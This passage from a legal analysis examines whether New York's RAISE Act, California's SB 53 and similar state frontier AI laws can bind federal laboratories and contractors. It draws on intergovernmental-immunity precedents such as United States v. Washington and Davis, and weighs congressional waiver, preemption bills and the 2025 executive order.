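That case came from Hanford, a site in Washington State where the federal government made nuclear weapons material from the Second World War onward. The work left a huge amount of chemical and radioactive waste that will take decades and billions of dollars to clean up. Private federal contractors employ most of the clean-up workers. Others work for the state, other private companies or the federal government itself.

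A worker who claims compensation for an illness normally has to show that the job caused it. In 2018 Washington reversed that rule for federal contract workers at Hanford. The state would presume that the work had caused certain diseases, and an employer could rebut the presumption only with clear and convincing evidence. The presumption lasted for the worker's lifetime and did not cover state employees or other private workers at the same site. The federal government paid the contractors' compensation claims, so it paid for the more generous rule.

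The United States sued and lost in two lower courts. After the Supreme Court agreed to hear the case, Washington replaced the law with one that covered anyone working at a "radiological hazardous waste facility," whoever the employer was. The state argued that this made the case moot. But the federal government said that between $17 million and $37 million in claims under the old law was still at stake, and the justices decided the case.

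In *United States v. Washington* (2022), Justice Stephen Breyer wrote for a unanimous Supreme Court that Washington's 2018 law was discriminatory on its face because it applied only to people doing federal work and imposed costs on the federal government that state and private employers didn't bear.

Washington's main defense was that Congress had allowed the law. The state read the modern version of the 1936 statute from *Goodyear* as completely waiving immunity from workers' compensation laws, including those that singled out federal sites.

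Breyer thought Congress might have meant only to let states extend their general compensation laws to federal land. The statute's title refers to an "extension" of state laws, and its text describes a state authority applying the laws it already enforces. Washington noted that Congress had expressly ruled out discrimination in other waivers, such as one for environmental law, but not in this one. Breyer replied that silence wasn't clear permission to discriminate. Since the narrower reading was plausible, the waiver wasn't clear enough to save the law.

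He also explained why discrimination is especially dangerous. Voters usually keep a legislature from passing expensive laws because they pay part of the cost. But Washington State's voters had no reason to object to generous benefits that the federal government would fund, and some of them would receive the money.

The Court did not decide whether the replacement law was valid.

### The same model at Brookhaven and Stony Brook

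Brookhaven Science Associates, the company that Daniel Schiappa sued, took over Brookhaven National Laboratory in 1998. It is a limited liability company set up by the research nonprofit Battelle and the State University of New York's research foundation, which acted for Stony Brook University.

Suppose the company trains a frontier model at Brookhaven to help the Energy Department design new materials, and lets scientists in Manhattan use it. Brookhaven is probably a federal enclave, but the RAISE Act could still apply because the company has deployed the model elsewhere in the state. The company would have all the duties of a large frontier developer if it also meets the $500 million revenue test and a court rejects its main defense, that New York is directly regulating federal work.

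If a Stony Brook professor trained an identical model as academic research on Empire AI's machines, neither the university nor Empire AI would have any of those duties. A scientist with jobs at both Stony Brook and Brookhaven might work on both models.

#### The case for discrimination

The company would argue from Warren's sentence in *Phillips* that New York, which backs Empire AI and exempts it by name, should treat a federal research body doing similar work just as well. It wouldn't help New York to show that it wrote the exemption to support its universities and not to harm Brookhaven, because West Virginia made the same argument about its retired police officers and lost.

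*Davis* also helps the company. New York would probably argue that academic research is less dangerous than commercial AI. But if that were the reason, it could have exempted academic research by anyone, just as Michigan could have exempted small pensions from any source. Instead, a researcher has to work at an accredited New York college or university or through Empire AI, which is exempt even when it isn't doing academic research.

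The act's findings do little to justify exempting state institutions while binding federal contractors. The New York State Senate justified mandatory disclosure partly on the ground that some developers weren't voluntarily providing enough information, but it did not find that universities or Empire AI provided more than national laboratories did. Stolen weights from the Stony Brook model could also do as much damage as stolen weights from the Brookhaven one.

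The fee for the state's AI office may be the company's best example because it works much like a tax. The act doesn't specify how to calculate each developer's share. If the office cost $9 million a year and ten developers split it equally, each would pay $900,000. If one of the ten were Empire AI, which is exempt, the other nine would pay $1 million each. Warren similarly pointed out in *Phillips* that when Texas didn't tax businesses on state land, other local taxpayers, including those on federal land, had to make up the difference.

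The Energy Department would probably reimburse the company for this fee and its other compliance costs. As at Hanford, the federal government would then pay for a state rule that exempts the state's own institutions.

#### New York's reply

New York would first point out that the act mostly binds private AI companies and never mentions federal contractors. The Hanford law, by contrast, applied only to people doing federal work. Under New York's act, a company would have the same duties whether it trained a frontier model for the state or for the Energy Department.

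The law professor David Rubenstein gives this argument some support in *Within Bounds* (2026). He writes that a state may generally regulate federal contractors if it treats them at least as well as comparable private firms. He would also disregard motive and look at how the statute defines the favored group.

His rule about private firms works for a law without exemptions, such as a minimum wage that every employer has to pay, but it is too lenient when a state exempts its own institutions. Texas put roughly the same burden on businesses that rented from churches and charities as it put on Phillips, because those owners lost their tax exemption and could pass the cost on to their tenants. The tax was still invalid, because businesses that rented from the state bore a lighter burden.

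New York has a stronger argument that its university exemption also covers institutions the state doesn't run. It covers private universities such as Columbia and Cornell, and it appears to cover federal ones such as West Point and the Merchant Marine Academy, which are both accredited colleges in New York. Michigan's exemption, by comparison, left out every federal retiree.

The exemption also applies no matter who pays for the research. If the Energy Department gave Columbia a grant to train a materials model, Columbia would still be exempt. Brookhaven's operator would have to comply because it isn't a college, not because it works for the federal government. The operator could argue that this distinction denies the exemption to the federal government's main research institution in the state, but New York's law doesn't distinguish between federal and state research.

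The academic nature of university research might itself be a significant difference. University researchers usually publish their methods and train students. But scientists at national laboratories also publish much of their work, so a court might want evidence that the difference affects safety. New York could argue that a laboratory's research can be secret and serve military purposes, although that wouldn't distinguish an open materials project at Brookhaven from the same project at Stony Brook.

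The state might also cite *United States v. City of Detroit* (1958), in which the Supreme Court upheld a Michigan tax on businesses using tax-exempt property. The tax had an exception for property owned by state-supported schools, so the case looks very close to this one. But nobody had challenged that exception, and Warren said in *Phillips* that the case therefore gave no guidance on whether such an exception was valid.

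Breyer's concern about voters can support either side. Many of the companies that the RAISE Act regulates have no federal role in the work it covers, and they can lobby against it. New Yorkers who use their models may also bear some of the cost. But most of the largest developers are based outside New York, and the Act exempts the New York universities that might have objected most effectively to rules on research.

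### Which comparison decides the case

In all three tax cases, the state treated a larger group no better than the person who sued, but the Court still compared that person with the favored group.

| Case or law | Who complained, or might | Whom the state favored | Who else bore the burden |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Phillips* | A company leasing federal land | Companies leasing state land | Companies leasing from churches and charities |
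| *Davis* | A federal retiree | State and local retirees | Retirees with larger private pensions |
| *Dawson* | A retired US marshal | Certain retired state and local police and firefighters | Most other state retirees |
| *United States v. Washington* | The federal government, which paid its contractors' claims | State and private employers at Hanford | Nobody, under the 2018 law |
| RAISE Act | Brookhaven's operator | New York universities doing academic AI research, and Empire AI | Private AI companies |

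A judge who followed these cases would compare Brookhaven's operator with the exempt institutions. If the judge compared it with Google instead, New York would almost certainly win.

Even if a court compares the operator with the exempt institutions, the operator still has to resemble them to win. Under *Dawson*, courts should look at how the state has defined the favored group, and the two exemptions define it differently.

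The university exemption has a good chance of surviving. It covers accredited colleges in New York when they do academic research, and the operator isn't a college. A judge might decide that college status is a poor stand-in for the nature of the research, just as the source of a pension was a poor stand-in for its size in the Michigan case. But unlike pension source, college status doesn't separate federal institutions from state ones.

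Empire AI's exemption is more vulnerable. It names a single state-backed body and applies whatever that body does. A judge would have to decide what makes Empire AI different, and the obvious answer is that it provides computing for research in the public interest, which national laboratories also do. New York could reply that Empire AI mainly supplies computers and may never train a model itself. In that case the exemption would have little practical effect, and a judge might hesitate to strike down anything until Empire AI benefits from the exemption.

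Brookhaven's operator therefore has a reasonable claim based on Empire AI and a weaker one based on the universities, though no court has ruled on either. The preliminary ruling against California's mask ban, which exempted state officers but not federal agents, at least confirms that the rule against discrimination can defeat a safety regulation as well as a tax.

A commercial company would have more trouble making this argument. Most of the large AI companies have sold models to federal agencies, and if they could all compare themselves with Empire AI, the RAISE Act would bind almost none of the companies it was written for. A company that sells a chatbot to the Pentagon and to the public is not doing what Empire AI does. The argument would be more plausible for a separate research project that the company ran for a federal agency.

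### California's law has no such exemption

SB 53 doesn't exempt California's universities or CalCompute, so Livermore's operator can't point to a favored institution in the text. The act also doesn't apply where it conflicts with a federal contract. This treats federal contractors better than other companies, which intergovernmental immunity doesn't forbid.

A court could still create an unwritten exemption by holding that the University of California isn't a "person" under SB 53. The university could then train a frontier model without any duties under the law. The private company that runs Livermore would still have to comply, and it might argue that this difference in treatment is discrimination.

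California would have two good answers. First, the rule of interpretation that excluded the university would also exclude federal agencies, so it would treat the state and federal governments alike. Second, the university runs Berkeley Lab under a federal contract. If it were exempt from SB 53 there while Livermore's operator was not, two contractors for the same federal department would be treated differently because of who they were, not because they worked for the department.

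### Extending the exemption, ending it or blocking the law

If Brookhaven's operator won, New York would have to treat it as well as the exempt institutions, which the state could do by exempting the operator or by ending the institutions' exemption. The Supreme Court left states a similar choice after *Davis*: they could tax all government retirees or exempt all of them, Education Week (1989) reported. Virginia, which had a similar tax, ended the exemption for its own retirees, according to the Court's opinion in *Harper v. Virginia Department of Taxation* (1993). West Virginia's lawmakers faced the same choice after *Dawson*, the Associated Press (2019) reported.

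New York could likewise add national laboratories to its list of exemptions or repeal the one for Empire AI. *Dawson* suggests that New York wouldn't have to exempt every federal contractor. West Virginia could have complied by exempting only federal retirees who had done comparable jobs, so New York could limit a new exemption to federal research bodies that resemble the institutions it already exempts.

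A federal judge would probably forbid New York to enforce the RAISE Act against the operator for as long as Empire AI remained exempt. The act would continue to apply to Google and other private developers. Because the act lets a court strike out an invalid part and keep the rest, a judge could instead make the choice for the legislature and strike out Empire AI's exemption. But that would impose new duties on an institution that wasn't part of the lawsuit, and the operator would still have to comply with the act.

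The operator might also ask for a refund of any fees it had already paid to the state's AI office. In *Harper*, the Court held that *Davis* applied to taxes Virginia had collected before *Davis* was decided, though it left the exact remedy to the state's courts.

The operator's victory might not last. Washington rewrote its Hanford law within months after the Supreme Court agreed to hear the case, and New York could repeal a one-line exemption just as easily. The operator would then have to argue instead that New York was directly regulating federal work.

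## Could Congress let state AI laws in, or shut them out altogether?

Intergovernmental immunity belongs to the United States, so Congress can waive it. A waiver could let New York enforce the RAISE Act against Brookhaven's operator, or even against NASA. Congress could instead preempt the state laws, which would free both private companies and federal laboratories from them. As of early December 2026, it has done neither.

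### A waiver that works

The best model for letting state AI laws in is the workers' compensation statute that decided *Goodyear*, now section 3172 of title 40 of the US Code, because a court doesn't have to guess whether Congress meant state law to apply. Congress specified who may act (the state authority that enforces workers' compensation law), where (on federally owned land and at federal projects and buildings) and how far that authority extends (as if the state had exclusive jurisdiction over the place).

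Congress also kept federal jurisdiction for every other purpose and left federal employees under their own compensation scheme. If a scaffold collapsed at Ames, a contractor's electrician could claim under California law, while a NASA engineer hurt in the same accident would claim under federal law.

Even so, the Supreme Court has twice had to decide how far the statute goes, holding that it covered Ohio's extra award for broken safety rules but not Washington State's special rule for Hanford. An AI waiver would probably cause more disputes, because states had been passing compensation laws for about 25 years by 1936, whereas the oldest frontier AI law has been in force for less than a year.

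### What an AI waiver would have to name

Congress would have to decide which bodies a waiver of immunity would cover: agencies such as NASA, federally owned corporations, the operators of federal laboratories, or all of them. A waiver only removes a federal barrier, so the state's statute must still apply to the body. NASA, for example, would have no duties under the New York and Illinois laws until those states amended their definitions. Argonne's operator already fits Illinois's definition, so Illinois's law could bind it as soon as a waiver named laboratory operators.

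Congress would also have to list the duties it accepts. Kentucky lost *Hancock v. Train* because "requirements" could be read to cover emission limits but not permits, and "AI safety requirements" would leave the same doubt about whether New York's disclosure statement and fee were covered. Congress would have to choose a version of each state's law as well. If it accepted state laws "as amended," California could later add the kill switches and embedded auditors that Newsom has asked his agencies to study, and they would apply at Livermore automatically. If it accepted only the laws in force on a certain date, it would have to legislate again whenever it wanted federal bodies to follow a newer version.

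A waiver of immunity needs separate wording to cover penalties. Several environmental statutes also waive immunity, and less than six months after Ohio lost its penalty claim over the Fernald plant in 1992, Congress amended the hazardous waste statute so that states could collect fines for past violations. Congress might reasonably allow less for AI, because a $1 million penalty against NASA would move money from federal taxpayers to New York, and NASA's managers would pay nothing personally. A court order could instead make the agency file a missing report.

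The provisions on classified work would be the hardest to draft. Federal law already has a category of "national security systems," which covers computers used for intelligence, weapons and military command. Congress could exempt all of them, which would exclude much of El Capitan's work but still cover Berkeley's open science. However, that would also exempt some of the models that could do the most harm. More narrowly, Congress could let the president exempt particular projects for a year at a time, as the hazardous waste statute does for particular facilities. It could also have laboratories send classified incident reports to a federal inspector general with the right clearance, who would tell the state only that a report had been filed.

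### Should Congress pass one?

The first argument for a waiver is that model weights stolen from a federal laboratory could do as much damage as weights stolen from a nearby company, yet only the company would have to answer to the state. Without a waiver, the public depends on federal officials to disclose failures in their own systems. Congress has also accepted state oversight of federal pollution for decades, including at nuclear weapons sites.

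The pollution comparison is weaker than it looks, though. Contaminated groundwater mostly harms people nearby, so their state has a special claim to regulate it. A cyberattack or an engineered virus could harm people anywhere, and California's voters have no greater stake in preventing it than Ohio's. Marshall made a similar point about Maryland's bank tax in *McCulloch*.

A waiver would also subject one federal program to several sets of rules. If a laboratory's model were in use in both California and New York, the operator might have to report the same incident to each state by a different deadline. Congress could avoid this by writing a single set of federal duties for agencies and laboratories. Supporters of a waiver could answer that the executive branch would then both train the models and enforce the rules, unless Congress gave enforcement to a more independent body.

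### Publishing by choice or by contract

The federal government can do what the state laws require without a waiver. NASA could publish a framework covering every subject on New York's list and send the state an incident report within 72 hours. The president could order all agencies to do the same, though a later president could cancel the order.

For a laboratory, the Energy Department could put the duties in the operator's contract. It might require Livermore's operator to publish a framework, with redactions the department approves, before starting any training run above 10^26 operations, and to report thefts of weights within three days. The Pentagon could ask the same of a company that sells it a model. A contract can also go further than state law, for example by requiring outside tests that SB 53 leaves optional.

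Even if the department copied SB 53 into a contract word for word, the duty would still be federal. A federal contracting officer would decide whether the operator had complied, and could reduce its fee, order a correction or agree to drop the requirement. California isn't a party to the contract and couldn't collect SB 53's penalty for a breach.

California might argue that it could sue anyway because the contract was meant to benefit its residents. A California county tried something similar in *Astra USA v. Santa Clara County* (2011). Drug companies had signed agreements with the federal government that capped their prices for clinics serving poor patients, and the county, which ran some of those clinics, sued the companies for overcharging. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected the suit because the agreements only repeated duties that Congress had created by statute, and Congress hadn't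 given the clinics a right to sue over them. No federal statute would impose the duties in an AI clause of this kind, so the case isn't identical, but courts generally don't let outsiders enforce a government contract unless its terms clearly allow it.

A state can get some access by agreement. The Energy Department has long had agreements to pay states such as New Mexico to monitor pollution around some of its sites. A similar agreement on AI could give California officials early notice of incidents at Livermore. They would have only the access the agreement gave them, since an agency can share information but can't waive the immunity on Congress's behalf.

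### The executive order

The Trump administration has spent the past year trying to remove state AI laws. On July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a 10-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). President Trump then acted without Congress by signing Executive Order 14365 on December 11, 2025. The order required the attorney general to form an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge state AI laws and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of a federal broadband fund.

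The order didn't cancel any state law, and a president can't preempt one without authority from Congress or the Constitution. Alan Butler, director of the civil liberties group Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), made that argument within days, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The Commerce Department was supposed to publish a list of onerous state laws by March 11, 2026, but hadn't by late April, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) found that states were passing more AI laws six months after the order. Illinois enacted its frontier law the following month.

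On July 1, 2026, the Federal Trade Commission voted to seek comments on a policy statement under which federal law would implicitly preempt a law like Colorado's wherever the two conflicted. EPIC replied that the commission has no authority to preempt state law. Even if it has that authority, its proposal concerns the accuracy of what AI systems produce, which SB 53 barely addresses.

### Colorado and Minnesota

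The Justice Department's main case concerned a Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination in areas such as mortgages, university admissions and hiring. Elon Musk's company xAI sued over the law on April 9, 2026. According to Squire Patton Boggs' *The Colorado AI Act Hits a Wall* (2026), xAI argued that the law violated free speech, due process and equal protection, and interfered with interstate commerce.

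On April 24, the Justice Department (2026) announced that it was joining the case. It argued only that Colorado's law violated equal protection by requiring companies to prevent unintentional differences in outcomes by race or sex while exempting discrimination meant to increase diversity. Squire Patton Boggs called this the first federal move against a state AI law under the executive order. Jenner & Block was more cautious because the announcement didn't mention the task force.

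No court ruled on the claim. A magistrate judge paused the case on April 27, and Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) reported that Colorado would not enforce the law until the court decided whether to block it. On May 14, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement law based mainly on giving people notice. EPIC criticized the new law for dropping many safety and testing requirements.

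In August the Justice Department backed xAI again, this time against Minnesota's ban on AI tools that create fake nude images, according to Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026). The department filed a statement of interest, which lets the government give a court its views without becoming a party.

The department doesn't appear to have sued over SB 53. Its Colorado argument would be of little use against that law, which doesn't regulate discrimination or give diversity programs special treatment. A federal challenge to a frontier law would need a different theory. If the government sued to protect a national laboratory, it could rely on intergovernmental immunity, which is supported by far more case law than anything the department argued in Colorado.

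### The House bills

Congress could preempt the frontier laws directly. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft bill that would impose a three-year ban on state laws "targeting the development of AI models," in the words of Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*.

The draft *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* defines development as work done before deployment, including training, evaluation and the decision whether a model is safe enough to deploy. States could still regulate deployment and what happens afterward, and could enforce generally applicable laws. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) concluded that the draft could preempt all three states' frontier laws, but the definition might not displace every part of them. SB 53's safety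 framework governs testing before deployment, so the draft would preempt much of it. The transparency report is due when a developer deploys a model, so California could argue that this requirement survives. Whether a state could regulate a theft of model weights might depend on whether it happened before or after deployment.

In return, the draft would require developers to report critical incidents to the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and would require the largest developers to hire federally licensed auditors twice a year. A violation could cost a developer up to $1 million a day. These duties would also expire after three years.

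The draft would also let state attorneys general sue to enforce the federal duties. California could then sue Livermore's operator for breaking a federal rule, even though it probably can't sue it under SB 53. Intergovernmental immunity wouldn't be much of an obstacle, because Congress would have written the rule and authorized the state to enforce it. The operator would still have to meet the draft's definition of a developer, which requires more than $50 million in revenue, including its affiliates' revenue.

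It is less clear whether the draft would bind an agency such as NASA. The draft defines a frontier developer as an "entity" without defining that word. Elsewhere it mentions "public sector entities," which suggests the word can include government bodies. But the draft has a revenue test like those in the state laws, and it doesn't clearly waive NASA's sovereign immunity from penalties. If Congress wants federal AI duties to apply to federal agencies, it should name the agencies.

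Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, on July 23. It would stop states from placing "new substantive obligations" on developers in the areas of risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Those areas cover most of what SB 53 and the RAISE Act do, although a state would probably argue that duties already in force aren't "new."

On November 19, after the midterm elections, Trahan released a summary of a revised version with "floor preemption," which would preserve state laws that protect the public more than the federal act and preempt weaker ones. As of November 29, the full text had not been published, according to Broadband Breakfast.

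Bills that the current Congress hasn't passed will expire when it ends on January 3, 2027. Democrats will control the next House, which makes broad preemption less likely. But the president prefers light regulation and could veto any new AI bill, according to Londono's *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (2026), an article for the libertarian Cato Institute.

### The argument over preemption

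Supporters of preemption say companies can't easily follow different rules in each state. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a tech trade group, counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. Its chief economist, Trevor Wagener, estimated that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, mostly because faster AI adoption would raise tax revenue. Broadband Breakfast notes that this figure rests on CCIA's own assumptions. The estimate also covers state AI laws in general, so it is poor evidence about three frontier laws that bind only the largest developers and closely resemble one another.

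Obernolte and Trahan's June draft gives a better reason for federal rules on frontier models by describing their development as a matter of national economic importance and international competition. A national regulator could also review classified evidence that California can't see.

Opponents fear that Congress will remove the state rules without replacing them with anything as strong. EPIC said a White House proposal for a "minimally burdensome national standard" offered little protection. A safety group complained that the June draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The draft's timing supports the opponents' fear, since the section on state laws has no delayed start, while developers would have up to a year to hire their first auditor.

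Industry and labor groups also opposed the draft, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. The Institute for Law & AI called the draft the best attempt so far at a federal framework but said Congress shouldn't pass it without narrower preemption and stronger federal powers.

### What each choice would mean for federal computers

Conflicting state rules are a weak reason for preemption in NASA's case, because NASA is already immune from them. Preemption would matter much more to a company that trained a commercial chatbot on a shared machine at Argonne. That company probably has no immunity from Illinois's law, but a federal ban on state AI laws would protect it wherever it trained the model.

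| What Congress does | Company training its own chatbot | Livermore's operator on weapons work | NASA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | State law applies | Probably immune from state law | Immune from state law |
| Bars state laws on model development and sets federal duties | State duties on development end; federal duties apply | Gains a second defense against state law; federal duties apply if it fits the definition | Gains a second defense against state law; federal duties apply only if the statute clearly covers agencies |
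| Sets a federal floor | Federal duties and stricter state duties both apply | Federal duties apply if it fits the definition; probably still immune from state duties | Federal duties apply only if the statute clearly covers agencies; still immune from state duties |
| Waives immunity | State law applies | State law applies as far as the waiver allows | State law applies if both the waiver and the state's definition cover agencies |

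If Congress set a federal floor and wrote that stricter state laws "remain in effect," that clause probably would not let New York's RAISE Act bind federal agencies. A clause that saves a state law from preemption normally leaves it with the force it already had, and the RAISE Act had no force over NASA. New York might claim that Congress had agreed to this, but under the clear-statement rule from *Hancock*, a court would probably require Congress to mention federal agencies expressly.

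Preemption could also fail in court. In *Murphy v. National Collegiate Athletic Association* (2018), the Supreme Court struck down a federal law that stopped states from legalizing sports betting. It held that Congress can't order state legislatures not to pass laws. To preempt state law, a federal statute has to regulate private parties or give them rights. A bare moratorium on state AI laws would invite this challenge, although its defenders could argue that it gave developers a right to work free of state rules. The June draft would be safer because it also regulates large developers.

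If a court struck down a preemption statute, or the statute expired after three years, California could again enforce SB 53 against private companies, but NASA would still be immune.
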